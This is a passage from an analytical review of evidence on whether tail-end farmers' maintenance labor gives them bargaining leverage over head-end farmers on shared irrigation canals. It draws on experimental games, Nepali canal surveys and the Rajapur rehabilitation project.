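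The researchers had thought that head-enders might cooperate more if they faced the risk of heavy damage. This is close to the leverage argument, since head-enders who may soon have to rebuild need everyone's help. But we can't tell who got the water from the group earnings compared above.

Players in positions D and E invested less than those in A, B and C, and also earned less from their crops. The tokens they saved didn't make up for the lost water. The researchers counted a difference as significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Groups with more unequal crop earnings in the first ten rounds earned less in the next ten.

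In the group that earned the least after round 10, D never invested anything. D announced in the chat that 50 cents a round, the value of ten unspent tokens, was enough. The players upstream left no water for E, who complained more and more and invested nothing in rounds 7, 9 and 10. The canal failed in round 14, and without D's tokens the group never got it running again. The group that earned the most faced the same conditions, but its members quickly settled on investing 5 tokens each and agreed that the players downstream should earn something too.

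Tail-enders who stop contributing can thus do serious damage. But the head-enders in the failed group didn't share water despite plenty of warning. D doesn't seem to have been bargaining for water either, and had found a comfortable way out.

Another group stopped investing, not as a revolt but because its members decided in the chat that this would earn them the most, without realizing that the canal would collapse. They had averaged 27% on a quiz about the rules, compared with 55% for groups facing the same conditions.

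A chat rule barred players from making threats. The researchers presumably had threats outside the game in mind, but a tail-ender who took the rule literally could not threaten to withhold tokens unless the others shared the water.

### Head-enders as stationary bandits

Mancur Olson, the economist who argued that people with large stakes will pay for shared goods, described two kinds of bandit in 1993. Roving bandits steal whatever they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as taxes. He leaves people enough to make work worthwhile so that there will be something to take next year.

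A head-ender could take more than an equal share of the water but leave enough to keep the tail-enders contributing. In *Head-enders as stationary bandits*, Janssen and colleagues compared laboratory games at Arizona State with games in Colombian and Thai villages and found this pattern in both. Tail-enders revolted if the shares were very unequal.

Janssen and colleagues describe the village version in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*. In 2007, 120 people in six villages played it with pencil and paper, and 40 university students in Bogotá and Bangkok played it the next year. Players could not talk to each other. Each again had 10 tokens a round, and a unit of water was worth as much as a token kept. The amount of water rose in steps with the group's total investment, and 10 tokens or fewer produced none:

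| Units of water | Fewest tokens the group must invest |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 40 | 21 |
| 60 | 26 |
| 75 | 31 |
| 85 | 36 |
| 95 | 41 |
| 100 | 46 |

The tail-end players, D and E, have more to offer here than in the Arizona game. A, B and C can produce 60 units by investing all their tokens. If D and E add 11 tokens between them, production rises to 95. A stationary bandit at the head would willingly leave D and E 15 or 20 units in exchange for those 11 tokens.

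Over the first ten rounds, average investment did not differ significantly by position, but the upstream players, A and B, took far more water than the downstream players, D and E. E received less water on average than it had invested in tokens. The upstream players took so much that E would have done better to invest nothing, yet E mostly kept investing.

The group as a whole invested less after A took a large share of the water. It invested an average of 22.55 tokens in the round after A took 20% or less, and 17.71 in the round after A took 50% or more. Janssen and colleagues interpret the difference as retaliation. Part of it may arise instead because low investment left less water, and players tended to take larger shares when there was less water. A group that was already failing would therefore have both a greedy A and low investment in the next round.

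Even if the whole drop in investment was retaliation, it was probably too small to make A share equally. An investment of 17.71 tokens produces about 20 units of water, and 22.55 tokens produces about 40. Half of 20 units is 10, which is more than the 8 units A would get from an equal fifth of 40. These figures are rough because they apply average investments to a table with large steps, but they suggest that A got more water by taking half and accepting the smaller canal.

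Retaliation was harsher in groups that had set a quota. After round 10, each group voted on how to allocate water, and seven of the 32 groups chose a quota that entitled every player to a fifth of it. An inspector checked in any round when a die landed on six. Under the quota, groups invested 26.9 tokens after A took a fifth or less, and 14.8 after A took half or more. The larger investment produces about 60 units of water, of which a fifth is 12. The smaller one produces between 5 and 20, of which half is at most 10, so A no longer gained by taking the larger share. A took half or more in only ten rounds, so the evidence is thin, but it makes sense that people punish more readily when everyone knows what counts as too much.

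Of the 32 groups, 22 voted to rotate the order in which players took water. Players then invested more when they were first in line, but they also took most of the water. They invested less when they were further back, and the groups' earnings fell. This supports the premise that people won't do much for a canal that brings them little water. It also suggests that rotation may not stop whoever is at the head of the canal from taking too much.

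Head-end players (position A) who had more trust in their community took larger shares of the water. Janssen and colleagues suggest that they trusted the others not to retaliate. If so, the less trusting players took less because they feared retaliation, which is what the leverage argument requires. But the study measured trust with a survey about village life, and trusting people may differ in other ways.

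Villagers at position E took only 73% of the water that reached them in the first ten rounds, while students at E took everything. Nobody was downstream of E to use the remaining water or withhold labor, so fear of a strike can't explain the villagers' restraint. It could be modesty or a habit from real life, or perhaps some players misunderstood the game.

The basic pattern, in which head-enders hold back and tail-enders invest, is robust. Janssen, Anderies and Joshi (2011) studied it in a laboratory game with chat in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*. Jarke-Neuert (2023) repeated the experiment in another laboratory, with more statistical power and a preregistered analysis plan, and found the same results more strongly. *Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* (2012) describes a two-player game in which upstream players gave a larger share of the water to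 downstream players who had invested more.

Jarke-Neuert describes head-enders as behaving fairly of their own accord and tail-enders as reciprocating. But a head-ender who only wanted tail-enders to contribute tokens in the next round would leave the same amount of water. Repeating the experiment makes the pattern more certain but doesn't distinguish between these motives.

### Tail-enders who kept paying

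Javaid and Falk (2013) ran an irrigation game with 176 farmers in eight villages in Punjab, Pakistan, where people depend on the canal network of the Indus basin. The farmers invested close to the amount that would maximize the group's earnings, even though at first they could neither talk nor punish anyone. Tail-enders invested as much as head-enders and continued to do so even though they earned less. In *Incorporating local institutions in irrigation experiments*, a study of 160 farmers, Javaid and Falk (2015) again attribute the equal investment to a strong social norm.

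This counts against the simple version of the threat, in which tail-enders contribute only as long as they get a fair share of the water. If the norm makes tail-enders contribute no matter how little water they get, and head-enders know it, head-enders can take more without losing those contributions. Yet the Punjabi head-enders took less water than they could have. Javaid and Falk think this restraint could also be a norm, or the strategy of a "stationary bandit", who limits what he takes so that others keep producing.

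The result is less damaging to the bargaining model because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Where hired labor is cheap, the model predicts that tail-enders will do all their work and still end up with much less than head-enders. A successful bargain can therefore involve equal work for unequal rewards when one side has little leverage. In Colombia and Thailand, however, the average player at E, the tail-end position, kept contributing even after their water was worth less than the tokens they put in, which is more awkward for the model.

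American students were less patient. Baggio, Rollins and colleagues (2015), in *Irrigation experiments in the lab*, had 80 Arizona State students play the game without talking and with varying rainfall. After the first round, D and E invested significantly less than A, and groups invested less after rounds in which the water was divided unequally. Upstream players' behavior affected investment much more than rainfall did. E already invested less in the first round, before anyone had taken any water. These students seem to have expected bad treatment, which would make it hard for even a generous head-ender to win them over.

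Tail-enders cut their contributions in Arizona but not in Punjab. The games differed in several ways, including what players could learn about each other, so nationality or farming experience may not be the cause. But Punjabi farmers have a duty to maintain real canals, and presumably that sense of duty influenced how they played. A village that teaches everyone to turn up for canal work whatever the circumstances gets a well-kept canal, but its tail-enders lose some of their leverage.

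Javaid and Falk also tried giving groups new institutions. In the 2013 analysis, tail-enders earned more when they could talk or call on a traditional authority, and groups that could fine one another earned less. In the 2015 article, these changes had no significant effect on group investment, which was already high. But when head-enders faced possible external sanctions, they took so much less water that tail-enders couldn't use all that remained.

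Fear of an outside sanction can clearly make head-enders take less water. But such a sanction differs from a tail-ender's refusal to work. It worked badly here because it gave head-enders no reason to care whether tail-enders could use the water.

### What the games leave out

The stakes in these experiments were small. The Arizona students in the Anderies game earned an average of $21.66 for about 70 minutes, including $5 for showing up. The villagers in Colombia and Thailand typically earned one or two days' wages in three hours, which was a meaningful sum for them, but their families' food did not depend on it.

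The small stakes probably make tail-enders look stronger than they are on real canals. A player who refuses to invest in the Anderies game keeps 10 tokens, more than half of what full cooperation would bring. A farmer who refuses to work on a real canal saves some effort but may lose the year's crop. The games may also understate tail-enders' leverage, because players interact for only about an hour, while an upstream farmer who cheats a neighbor may have to live beside him for decades.

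Randomly assigning positions helps isolate the effect of location, but it removes the wealth and connections that often come with land at the head. Cardenas, Rodríguez and Johnson (2015) instead recruited 639 people who actually lived upstream, midstream and downstream in four watersheds in Colombia and Kenya.

Behavior in these games has some connection to behavior on real canals. *Collective action in games as in life* (2017) describes an experiment with 800 rice farmers in Haiti, 300 of whom were randomly chosen to play games about contributing to shared canals. Over the next planting season, those who played were 66% more likely than the others to volunteer for canal cleaning, apparently because the games changed what they expected their neighbors to do. Games may therefore help improve canal maintenance, but they are harder to use as a measure of how farmers already behave, since playing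 seems to change that behavior. The result also concerns volunteering for maintenance, which is different from leaving water for other farmers.

Recent experiments have mostly changed what players know or which rules they follow. In *Social Learning Through Water Games in the Field* (2024), Bernal-Escobar, Cárdenas and colleagues ran a game twice, several months apart, with about 200 villagers in Guasca, Colombia. Talking face to face made groups more productive and fairer. In one of the two communities, the researchers also held a workshop about the first results. Together, the games and workshop led players to contribute more and upstream players to take less.

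Head-enders took less water after the workshop, even though it didn't make the tail-enders' tokens any more useful, so how much they share can't depend only on how much they need those tokens. A defender of the leverage argument could reply that people may not act on their dependence until somebody points it out. A head-ender who learns in a workshop that taking too much water shrinks the canal in the next round is learning about leverage that tail-enders already had.

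*From position to payoff* (Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues, 2026) reports a game with 60 rice farmers in northern Bangladesh who irrigate from shared pumps. The farmers played 30 rounds in groups of five, contributing first and then taking water in turn. A farmer earned about 2 tokens less per round for each place further back, so the last farmer earned about 8 fewer than the first. How much a farmer took depended mainly on how much water was left, and hardly at all on past shortages or on what the other farmers had done. Upstream farmers therefore do not seem to have been carefully limiting what they took to keep downstream farmers contributing.

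Zaman and colleagues compared the basic game with crop-based water quotas, and with a rotating order backed by random audits and fines. The quotas stopped farmers from taking more than their allowance, but those farthest downstream still ran short. Every group played the three versions in the same order, so some of the differences could come from practice or fatigue. *Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (Gnanasubramaniam, 2025), registered in November 2025, describes another irrigation experiment, on how position and climate variability affect cooperation.

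In the canal games whose results are described here, researchers varied the rainfall, the damage, the rules or the chance to talk. They didn't compare a canal that needs the tail-enders' contributions with one that doesn't, which is the comparison needed to test the leverage argument. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2013) came close in *Linking Appropriation of Common Resources and Provision of Public Goods*. They found that a shared resource is destroyed more slowly when the people who take from it must also provide a public good. But they studied commons in general, not the position of a head-ender who can take water first.

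Giving each player in the Anderies game 6 tokens a round instead of 10 would come closer to testing this leverage. All five players could still raise 30 tokens, enough to maintain the canal, but A, B and C could raise only 18. Even if they invested everything from the start, their canal would run dry by round 8 without help from D or E. Researchers could compare these groups with others that have the same total but give A, B and C enough tokens to manage alone. If head-enders left more water only when they needed the tail-enders' contributions, it would be hard to attribute the extra water to courtesy.

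## Field surveys of canals with and without permanent headworks

Permanent headworks take away head-enders' need for tail-enders' work, a change that none of the irrigation games tested. If the leverage argument is right, permanent headworks should widen the head-tail gap, the difference in water supply between the top and the bottom of a canal. Researchers can compare canals in Nepal, where many have concrete headworks and many have headworks of brush and stone.

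Nepali surveys find that tail-enders fare worse on canals with permanent headworks than on canals without them. But permanent headworks often came with a government department that ran the canal, and engineers didn't choose their sites at random. Tail-enders could fare worse because they lost the leverage their maintenance labor gave them, because the department replaced the farmers' own rules, or because the engineers built on large or difficult sites where the tail would have been dry anyway.

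### How researchers built the Nepal database

Most of the evidence comes from the Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems database, which grew out of a 1989 trip to Nepal. The American aid agency USAID had sent Ostrom and two colleagues to evaluate the country's decentralization program. Ostrom recalled in her keynote that the program was about as centralized as it could be, and officials soon convinced the team that a review would achieve little. The team decided instead to compare farmer-managed canals with agency-managed canals, which a government department runs.

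The team gathered 135 case studies and filled in the same form for each (Shivakoti and Ostrom 1993). Many forms had gaps because the case studies focused on other questions. With money from the Ford Foundation, the team visited 80 canals to find the missing facts and check the existing entries, which proved quite accurate.

John Ambler of the Ford Foundation worried that if most farmer-managed canals were small and most agency-managed ones large, differences between them might be due to size rather than who ran them. The team therefore added larger farmer-managed canals and smaller agency-managed ones, which gave it more medium-sized canals of both types to compare. The differences it had already found grew stronger. By 2000 the analysis covered 231 canals, 183 farmer-managed and 48 agency-managed.

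The form records water supply in categories, such as whether the tail gets an adequate and predictable supply. These categories are much less precise than the flow readings that Martin and Yoder took twice a day on the Thulo Kulo, and they depend on somebody's judgment of what counts as adequate, but taking such readings on 231 canals would have been impractical.

### Less water at the tail

Ostrom and Gardner compared the two types of canal season by season. Rivers are full during the monsoon, so winter and spring are the real test of whether head-enders leave water for others. In those seasons, three times as many farmer-managed as agency-managed canals got abundant water to the tail, as Regmi reports in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*. (This presumably compares the share of each group, since the database contains far more farmer-managed canals.)

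The later analysis of 231 canals found a larger difference. According to Ostrom, 53% of the farmer-managed canals (roughly 97 of 183) predictably delivered adequate water to the tail, compared with 11% of the agency-managed ones (roughly 5 of 48). Almost half of the farmer-managed canals also failed to do so, which shows that farmer management does not guarantee a reliable supply at the tail.

These figures concern who runs the canal. The main source on the effect of the headworks themselves is Lam's 1998 study, which Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson summarize. Lam used 127 canals from the database, 104 of them farmer-managed, and surveyed nearly 25 more. The average canal in the database sample had 585 users, compared with the Thulo Kulo's 105 households. Lam scored canals on physical condition, agricultural productivity and water delivery, which included how equally farmers shared the water and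 how reliably it reached the tail.

Canals with modern headworks did worse on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The three scores were only loosely related to each other, so they provide partly separate evidence. Lost leverage would directly explain why less water reaches the tail, but it would explain a canal's poor condition only if tail-enders who got less water stopped working on the canal and nobody else made up the difference.

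Ostrom also reported that canals in the database performed well when their beds and banks were fully lined with a material such as cement to stop leaks. In the same database, farmers tended to share water more equally between head and tail where a canal required a lot of labor.

The labor pattern is these surveys' most direct evidence on the leverage argument, because headworks matter to that argument only through the labor they save. But fairer water sharing could also lead to more labor, since farmers who get a fair share of the water may be willing to work more days.

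### Concrete or the department?

Ostrom (1999) summarized Lam's work by comparing crude canals of mud, rock and sticks with canals that had concrete and iron headworks *and* a national agency in charge. The crude canals had significantly higher yields, but the two groups differ in both structure and management, so this comparison can't separate them. Separating them takes all four combinations:

| Who runs the canal, and its headworks | Expected gap if lost leverage is the cause | Expected gap if replaced rules are the cause |
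| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers, brush and stone | Narrow | Narrow |
| Farmers, permanent | Wide | Narrow |
| Agency, brush and stone | Narrow, if farmers do the repairs | Wide |
| Agency, permanent | Wide | Wide |

The two explanations make different predictions only for canals in the middle rows. Lam's statistical analysis goes further than a comparison of the top and bottom rows because it accounted for several features of each canal at once. But how well it can separate the effect of permanent headworks from the effect of management depends on how many canals fall in the middle rows, and most of the permanent headworks in Nepal were on agency-managed canals.

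Agency management can also cause tail-enders to lose leverage, because a department that sends its own workers to repair a brush diversion replaces tail-enders' labor just as a permanent concrete headworks does. An analysis that attributes every difference associated with the agency to "management" may therefore understate how much leverage matters.

The summary of the report *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal* attributes the poor performance of government-managed canals mainly to the agencies' failure to give farmers a sense of ownership, which would make them more willing to maintain the canal and cooperate. The lack of ownership could hurt a canal even if the head-enders still needed every worker they could get.

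The Chiregad project in western Nepal shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of permanent headworks from that of other changes. Five farmer-managed canals had supplied five villages with adequate water. The USAID-funded project replaced the canals with a single system that had permanent headworks and cement lining. Regmi recounts that the irrigation department also appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old canals' water managers. Afterward only three of the five villages got water consistently. The new headworks may have made some villages' labor unnecessary, but the people who knew how to share the water had also lost their positions.

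### Comparing only farmer-managed canals

Leaving out agency-managed canals is one way to remove the effect of management. *Factors Affecting Collective Actions in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems of Nepal* (Dhakal, Davidson and Farquharson, 2018) does this, using 232 canals from a later version of the database. It uses ordinal regression, a method for outcomes in ranked categories, to identify which canal features are associated with good maintenance and with trust among the canal's farmers.

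| Feature of the canal | Coefficient for maintenance | Coefficient for trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent headworks | −0.004 (not significant) | −1.412 (significant at 5%) |
| Lining | 0.874 (significant at 5%) | 1.026 (significant at 5%) |

Dhakal and colleagues conclude that permanent headworks reduce trust and make no clear difference to maintenance, while lining improves both. The maintenance result is consistent with the leverage argument, since head-enders with permanent headworks may be able to keep the canal in decent shape by themselves.

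Trust could have fallen because head-enders started taking more water, or simply because farmers stopped meeting every spring to plan the repairs. Dhakal and colleagues did not analyze how much water reached the tail, although the database has entries on it. The same regression with tail-end water as the outcome would be a much better test of leverage.

Even the trust result is uncertain, because the article is inconsistent about the headworks. According to the text, almost 68% of the canals have temporary headworks, but a table lists 157 canals with permanent headworks and 71 with temporary ones. If somebody swapped the labels in the data as well as in the table, the result is the opposite of the article's conclusion.

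The signs of the coefficients are also hard to interpret. In the list of variables, a lined canal is coded 1 and an unlined one 0, but an economically *inefficient* canal is coded 2 and an efficient one 1. Dhakal and colleagues take positive coefficients to mean that lining and efficiency are both good for maintenance, but under the printed coding, those two readings can't both be right. They may have recoded a variable without saying so, but a reader can't tell which one.

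Leaving out agency-managed canals may not remove the agency's influence either. The earlier analysis covered 231 canals, 48 of them run by an agency, while the later version covers 255, with only 20 run by an agency. The drop may be due to Nepal's handover of government canals to farmers, which began in the 1990s. If so, some of the "farmer-managed" canals have headworks that the government built and farmers who spent years under its rules.

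### Large canals and difficult rivers

Ostrom said that farmer-managed canals did better even after the researchers accounted for size, slope and other physical features. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two types of management, especially since the team also added medium-sized canals. These results are weaker evidence about the effect of headworks, because engineers also choose where to build headworks within each type.

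Statistical adjustment works only for features that the survey recorded. Engineers may build permanent headworks where floods keep destroying brush ones, and the tails of those canals may already have been dry for decades. Comparing them with canals on gentler rivers would make permanent headworks look worse than they are. The bias could also go the other way if a department preferred easy sites where its projects were likely to succeed.

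In Regmi's study of farmer-managed canals in Chitwan, a district in southern Nepal, canals on the flatter rivers that flow east or west had water for more months, were in better condition and supported more crops than canals on the steep rivers that flow south out of the hills. The flatter rivers run all year. The steep rivers are seasonal, and canals that draw on them pass through landslide zones and need frequent repairs to their diversions. A survey that didn't account for the type of river could easily misattribute these differences to the headworks.

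Yet farmers on the steep rivers followed their rules significantly better. One possible explanation is leverage, since a diversion that keeps washing out gives everyone a reason to stay on good terms with the people who help rebuild it. But these farmers also had less water, and scarcity may make people watch each other more closely regardless of how much repair work is needed. Suhler's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Common-Pool Resources* (2010) likewise found that both location and type of management affected the chance of cooperation on Nepali canals.

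Sites also differ in wealth. Lam found worse water delivery where farmers' incomes differed widely. But *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the Mid-Hills of Nepal* points out that land with easy access to water is worth more, so unequal access to water may be both a cause and a result of unequal wealth. Ostrom and Gardner describe a Nepali canal where the richer farmers are at the tail, and according to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, it is better maintained than canals with poorer tail-enders. This fits the bargaining model, since rich tail-enders can contribute more and hold out longer in a dispute, but rich people often get good service without making threats.

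### The canals that disappeared

A survey can include only canals that still exist. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note that a farmer-managed canal disappears if its users can't organize or their conflicts become too severe, while an agency-managed one survives. They make this point about social divisions, but it applies especially to headworks.

Suppose head-enders on 100 canals with brush headworks decide how much water to share without considering labor. On 50 canals they share generously, and on the other 50 they take everything. Where they take everything, the tail-enders stop working, the head-enders can't keep up with the repairs, and the canals go dry. A researcher who arrives ten years later finds only the 50 canals where head-enders share, all with plenty of water at the tail. Permanent headworks keep a canal running even when head-enders take everything, so a survey of canals with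 permanent headworks would find both generous sharing and none.

The survey would then find fairer sharing on canals with brush headworks, even though no head-ender had changed his behavior out of fear of a strike. Tail-enders' labor would still matter, because canals with greedy head-enders fail without it. But building permanent headworks on one of the surviving canals might do its tail-enders little harm, since its head-enders were already generous. If the leverage argument is right, those head-enders would start taking more water.

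Following the same canals before and after permanent headworks are built would help separate these possibilities. The SES Library has a case file from a group of 19 farmer-managed canals in the Indrawati River basin, which researchers have visited repeatedly. Old surveys may also be a poor guide to present-day canals. *Institutional Change of Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems* (2024) describes how multiple pressures on Nepali farming have changed the institutions that run the canals.

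### Why lining is different

Lining a canal stops water from seeping out on the way down, which helps tail-enders most because their water travels farthest. But it can also reduce the work of patching leaks and clearing weeds, which makes tail-enders' labor less valuable to head-enders.

The first effect can hide the second, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose head-enders let 100 units of water pass, and lining the canal cuts the share that seeps away before the tail from 40% to 10%. The tail then gets 90 units instead of 60. If head-enders now need less help and let only 80 units pass, the tail still gets 72. Tail-enders have lost some of their leverage but have more water than before the lining. They would be worse off only if head-enders let fewer than about 67 units pass.

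The good performance of lined canals in Nepal is compatible with the leverage argument but does little to support it, because a canal that leaks less should deliver more water to its tail even if leverage has no effect.

Lining a canal doesn't remove the work of rebuilding brush headworks, so the leverage argument implies that lining should help tail-enders most where the headworks are temporary. Where the headworks are permanent, head-enders may be able to keep much of the water that lining saves. Researchers could check this by estimating the effect of lining separately for the two kinds of headworks.

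Evidence from elsewhere is less favorable to lining. Dhakal and colleagues note that Bardhan's survey in southern India found worse maintenance on lined canals, which Bardhan called surprising. Perhaps farmers let the rest of the canal decay once they no longer had to work on it as often. Or perhaps the government lined the canals that were already in the worst condition.

### Surveys outside Nepal

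Tail-enders' willingness to cooperate seems to depend on getting water. The Philippine survey by Fujita and colleagues covered canals that the government had transferred to their users. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report that systems performed worse after the transfer if the head had had plenty of water and the tail little before it. Performance meant having maintenance rules, coordinating the rice crop, taking turns with the water and organizing people to watch for cheating.

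This is more informative than a survey that measures everything in the same year, because poor cooperation after the transfer can't have caused a dry tail before it. A difficult site could still have caused both. Even if it didn't, the result wouldn't show that head-enders share more water when they need help.

The categories "head" and "tail" may also be too crude. Manero, Wheeler and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Head Versus Tail-End Dichotomy on Yield and Farm Incomes*, combined household surveys with plot maps on two farmer-run schemes in southern Tanzania, Kiwere and Magozi. Rice yields were lower at both the head and the tail, after adjusting for other features of the farms and households, and neither location had a significant effect on farm incomes. But farmers farther along the secondary canals, which branch off the main canal, had lower yields and incomes.

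A farmer near the bottom of the main canal can do reasonably well by being first on a branch, while a farmer near the intake can be last on one. A survey that records only whether "the tail" gets enough water will miss this. It may also miss who has leverage over whom, since the last farmer on a branch needs the neighbors just upstream to share water, whatever happens at the headworks.

The two Tanzanian schemes divide water differently. Kiwere has a daily schedule that gives tail-enders the mornings and head-enders the afternoons. At Magozi, every member has a right to water, but by informal custom the plots nearest the intake and the main canal get water first, from December to February. Farmers downstream wait until March or April, when upstream farmers drain their fields for the harvest. In 2015, a dry year, parts of Magozi's tail got no water.

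Kiwere's schedule may result from its longer irrigation season and different crops rather than from stronger tail-enders. Kiwere irrigates all year and grows mainly vegetables, while Magozi may take water only in the rainy season and grows rice. Manero and colleagues did not set out to measure how much maintenance each farmer does, so their results can't show whether doing more maintenance gets a farmer more water on either scheme.

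In Usangu, a district in southern Tanzania, the researcher Bruce Lankford found that head-enders transplant their rice in December and January while tail-enders, still waiting for water, work as farm laborers. If the tail-enders work on the head-enders' fields, taking the water first gives head-enders a supply of workers who need wages. Cheap hired labor weakens tail-enders' position in the bargaining model, and here the head-enders' own use of the water may help keep that labor cheap.

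## What happens to a canal after outside money, concrete or cash wages arrive

Few records cover a canal both before and after its head-enders stopped needing help with maintenance. Some of the fullest come from Nepal.

### Nineteen canals that farmers helped rebuild

In 1985, Nepal's Water and Energy Commission Secretariat and the International Irrigation Management Institute set up a program to help 19 canals in the country's middle hills. Lam and Ostrom compared the canals' condition in 1985, 1991 and 1999 to see whether any gains lasted (*Analyzing the Dynamic Complexity of Development Interventions*, 2010).

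The program paid for only part of the improvements, and the farmers did the labor themselves. They could veto the engineers' designs, and they wrote their own rules for running the canals. In a later book on the program, *Improving Irrigation in Asia*, Ostrom, Lam and colleagues praise it for letting farmers use their local knowledge to decide how to operate their systems.

The average canal irrigated 37.1 hectares in 1985, 52.6 in 1991 (up 42%) and 58.8 in 1999 (up another 12%). New fields often lie beyond the old tail, so the growth suggests that water was traveling farther. But the original tail-enders didn't necessarily get more, because they may have had to share with the new fields. A few canals that opened up large areas could also account for much of the rise.

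Lam and Ostrom also looked at how efficiently the works delivered water, how much farmers grew at the tail, and whether some farmers consistently went without. Improvements lasted on some canals and faded on others. To find out why, they used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. They considered five conditions: continued help with the structures, formal rules, fines, steady leadership, and joint maintenance by the farmers.

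Improvements lasted where canals had better structures and farmers also organized to run and maintain them. Better structures alone were not enough, and more than one combination of conditions was associated with success. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but there were only 19 canals, so the analysis is better at describing successful canals than at identifying which condition made them succeed.

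The leverage argument is one explanation for why the program's terms might work. Head-enders couldn't get the new structures without other farmers' labor, and tail-enders could object to a design that would leave them without water. The farmers also wrote their rules while they still needed each other, and such rules can stay in force after that need ends.

However, construction needs labor only once, and tail-enders' leverage depends on work that recurs every year. If the new structures reduced yearly repairs, the program gave head-enders some of the freedom that a fully donated weir would have given them. The leverage argument predicts that tail-end water supply declined most where the yearly work fell most. Joint maintenance, one of the five conditions, comes close to a test of this prediction, but it could be either a cause or a result of fair sharing.

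Training and leadership explain the results about as well as bargaining over labor does. A respected leader can persuade upstream farmers to share water, and farmers who have learned how a fair schedule works can adopt one, without anyone threatening to withhold maintenance labor. All 19 canals received help on similar terms, so comparing them can't show how much the terms mattered. Still, the program is good evidence that outside money doesn't have to ruin a farmer-managed canal.

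### Rajapur replaces 5,000 men with an excavator

Rajapur is a river island on the plains of western Nepal. Farmers there built six canal systems, which together serve about 15,500 hectares. The largest, the Budhi Kulo, draws its water from the Karnali River. *The water bringers* (Gill 2016) describes how up to 5,000 men used to camp at its intake every autumn for weeks or even months, digging out stones and silt with hand tools, often half under water. Each April, work parties tied together brushwood dams to turn water into the branch canals.

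In 1991 the Asian Development Bank approved a loan to rebuild the system. The National Planning Commission's *Effectiveness of Investment in Rajapur Irrigation Project* (2002), a government evaluation, puts the planned cost at $20.7 million, with $16.6 million from the bank, $2.2 million from the government and $1.9 million from the farmers. According to the Rajapur Irrigation Management Office's *Project Introduction*, the project built flood defenses, weirs where the branch canals begin, roads and a seasonal pontoon bridge. One of its aims was to distribute water more fairly across the area.

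The concrete weirs made more work because they had no way to release sediment, so it piled up. Monsoon floods used to wash the brushwood dams away and scour the canal bed clean. A committee for the whole island bought excavators, and one machine can now clear the main intake in weeks or even days. Village heads, called *barghars*, used to round up workers but now collect a few hundred rupees a year for each bigha of land (about two-thirds of a hectare) to pay for fuel and a driver.

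Head-enders therefore needed tail-enders' labor much less, and the 2002 evaluation did find water shortages at the tail. In three of the six village areas it covered, farmers reported too little water in the dry season. Deliveries at the tail fell 15–20% short of what crops critically needed, while farmers at the head and in the middle used a lot of water.

This is what the leverage argument predicts, but farmers had also gone from growing an average of 1.2 crops a year on each irrigated field in 1992 to 2.3 by 2002. The evaluation estimates that demand for water rose by about 22% and supply by about 5%. Gill reports that before the project, water usually ran short for only a week or two a year, around the time of rice seeding, but far fewer farmers then had a second crop to water. The tail could have run short in winter even if head-enders were as willing to share water as before.

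The evaluation is also rather unreliable. It gives the growth in irrigated land as 2.2% in one place, about 10% in another and 72% in a third. It reports that the project had largely ended the siltation, but the Rajapur Irrigation Management Office, drawing on the bank's 2003 completion report, lists heavy siltation and scarce water among the remaining problems. The later account is more believable because Gill explains how the weirs trap silt.

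The irrigation office also reports that the canals lacked an established way to distribute water and that farmers were dismantling structures at the smallest offtakes. It blames inexperience with the new works and Nepal's civil war, which had driven trained irrigation leaders off the island. The war makes the effect of the concrete even harder to determine.

Trouble over water began before the machines took over. Thapa's *Farmer Participation in Rajapur Irrigation Rehabilitation Project* draws on research that followed the project from September 1995. Farmers used to settle their own disputes, but during construction they began taking most of them to the project office. One conflict, between Bhimapur and Muraiya, went to the district administration and the police. Thapa calls this a growing "dependence syndrome" and blames a new farmers' committee that displaced the traditional leaders and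 then did not meet for several years.

A former project consultant gave Gill a milder account, in which the traditional leaders mostly just got new titles. Thapa's account probably deserves more weight here, because Thapa's group documented events as they happened. It also supports the explanation that the project damaged the farmers' rules. According to the evaluation, the six systems still had 2,697 maintenance workers in 2002, so farmers seem to have been taking their disputes to officials while the canals still depended on their labor.

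A more basic problem with treating Rajapur as a case of lost leverage is that bonded laborers couldn't credibly threaten to stay home. One canal leader estimated that they made up 75% of the men in the old work parties. They worked for a landlord in exchange for food, shelter and clothing, often to pay off a debt. A worker who disobeyed could face a fine or a beating. If anyone at the tail had leverage, it was the landlords and village heads who decided how many men to send.

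Nepal outlawed bonded labor in 2000, and young men increasingly left for cities or jobs abroad. When the excavators break down, canal leaders now struggle to find workers, and the workers they find are free to refuse. A breakdown may therefore give labor back some of its bargaining power for a few weeks.

### Waiting for the next donor

Rajapur may soon get outside money for another rehabilitation, little more than 20 years after the first project ended. The Early Warning System's *Climate Resilient Community-Managed Irrigation Project* (2023) summarizes an Asian Development Bank plan that includes this work.

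Araral (2005), in *Bureaucratic incentives, path dependence, and foreign aid*, studied this pattern of construction, decay and rehabilitation in the Philippines. Araral blames the incentives of irrigation agencies and argues that foreign aid can make those incentives worse. Some scholars had instead explained the pattern as a rational response to problems of timing and information.

Outside money can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. An agency has to find money every year to maintain its canals, but if it lets them fall apart, a donor may pay to rebuild them. Aid can also be fungible, meaning money given for one purpose can free up money for another. If a donor pays for canal repairs that the agency would have made anyway, the agency can spend its own repair budget on something else. *How does foreign aid affect the incentives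 of public bureaucracies?* (Araral 2009) models a donor and an agency whose main goal is to survive.

The Philippines began decentralizing the management of its public canals in the 1970s, and early studies made the reform famous as a success. *Decentralization Puzzles* (Araral 2006) revisited the reform about two decades later, using records of the irrigation agency's performance over time and data on 2,056 irrigation associations. It found a cycle in which too little maintenance led to worse structures, then poor water service, low harvests and low farm incomes. Farmers added to the problem by leaving the upkeep to others, and their temptation to do so depended on whether they were supposed to contribute labor or money.

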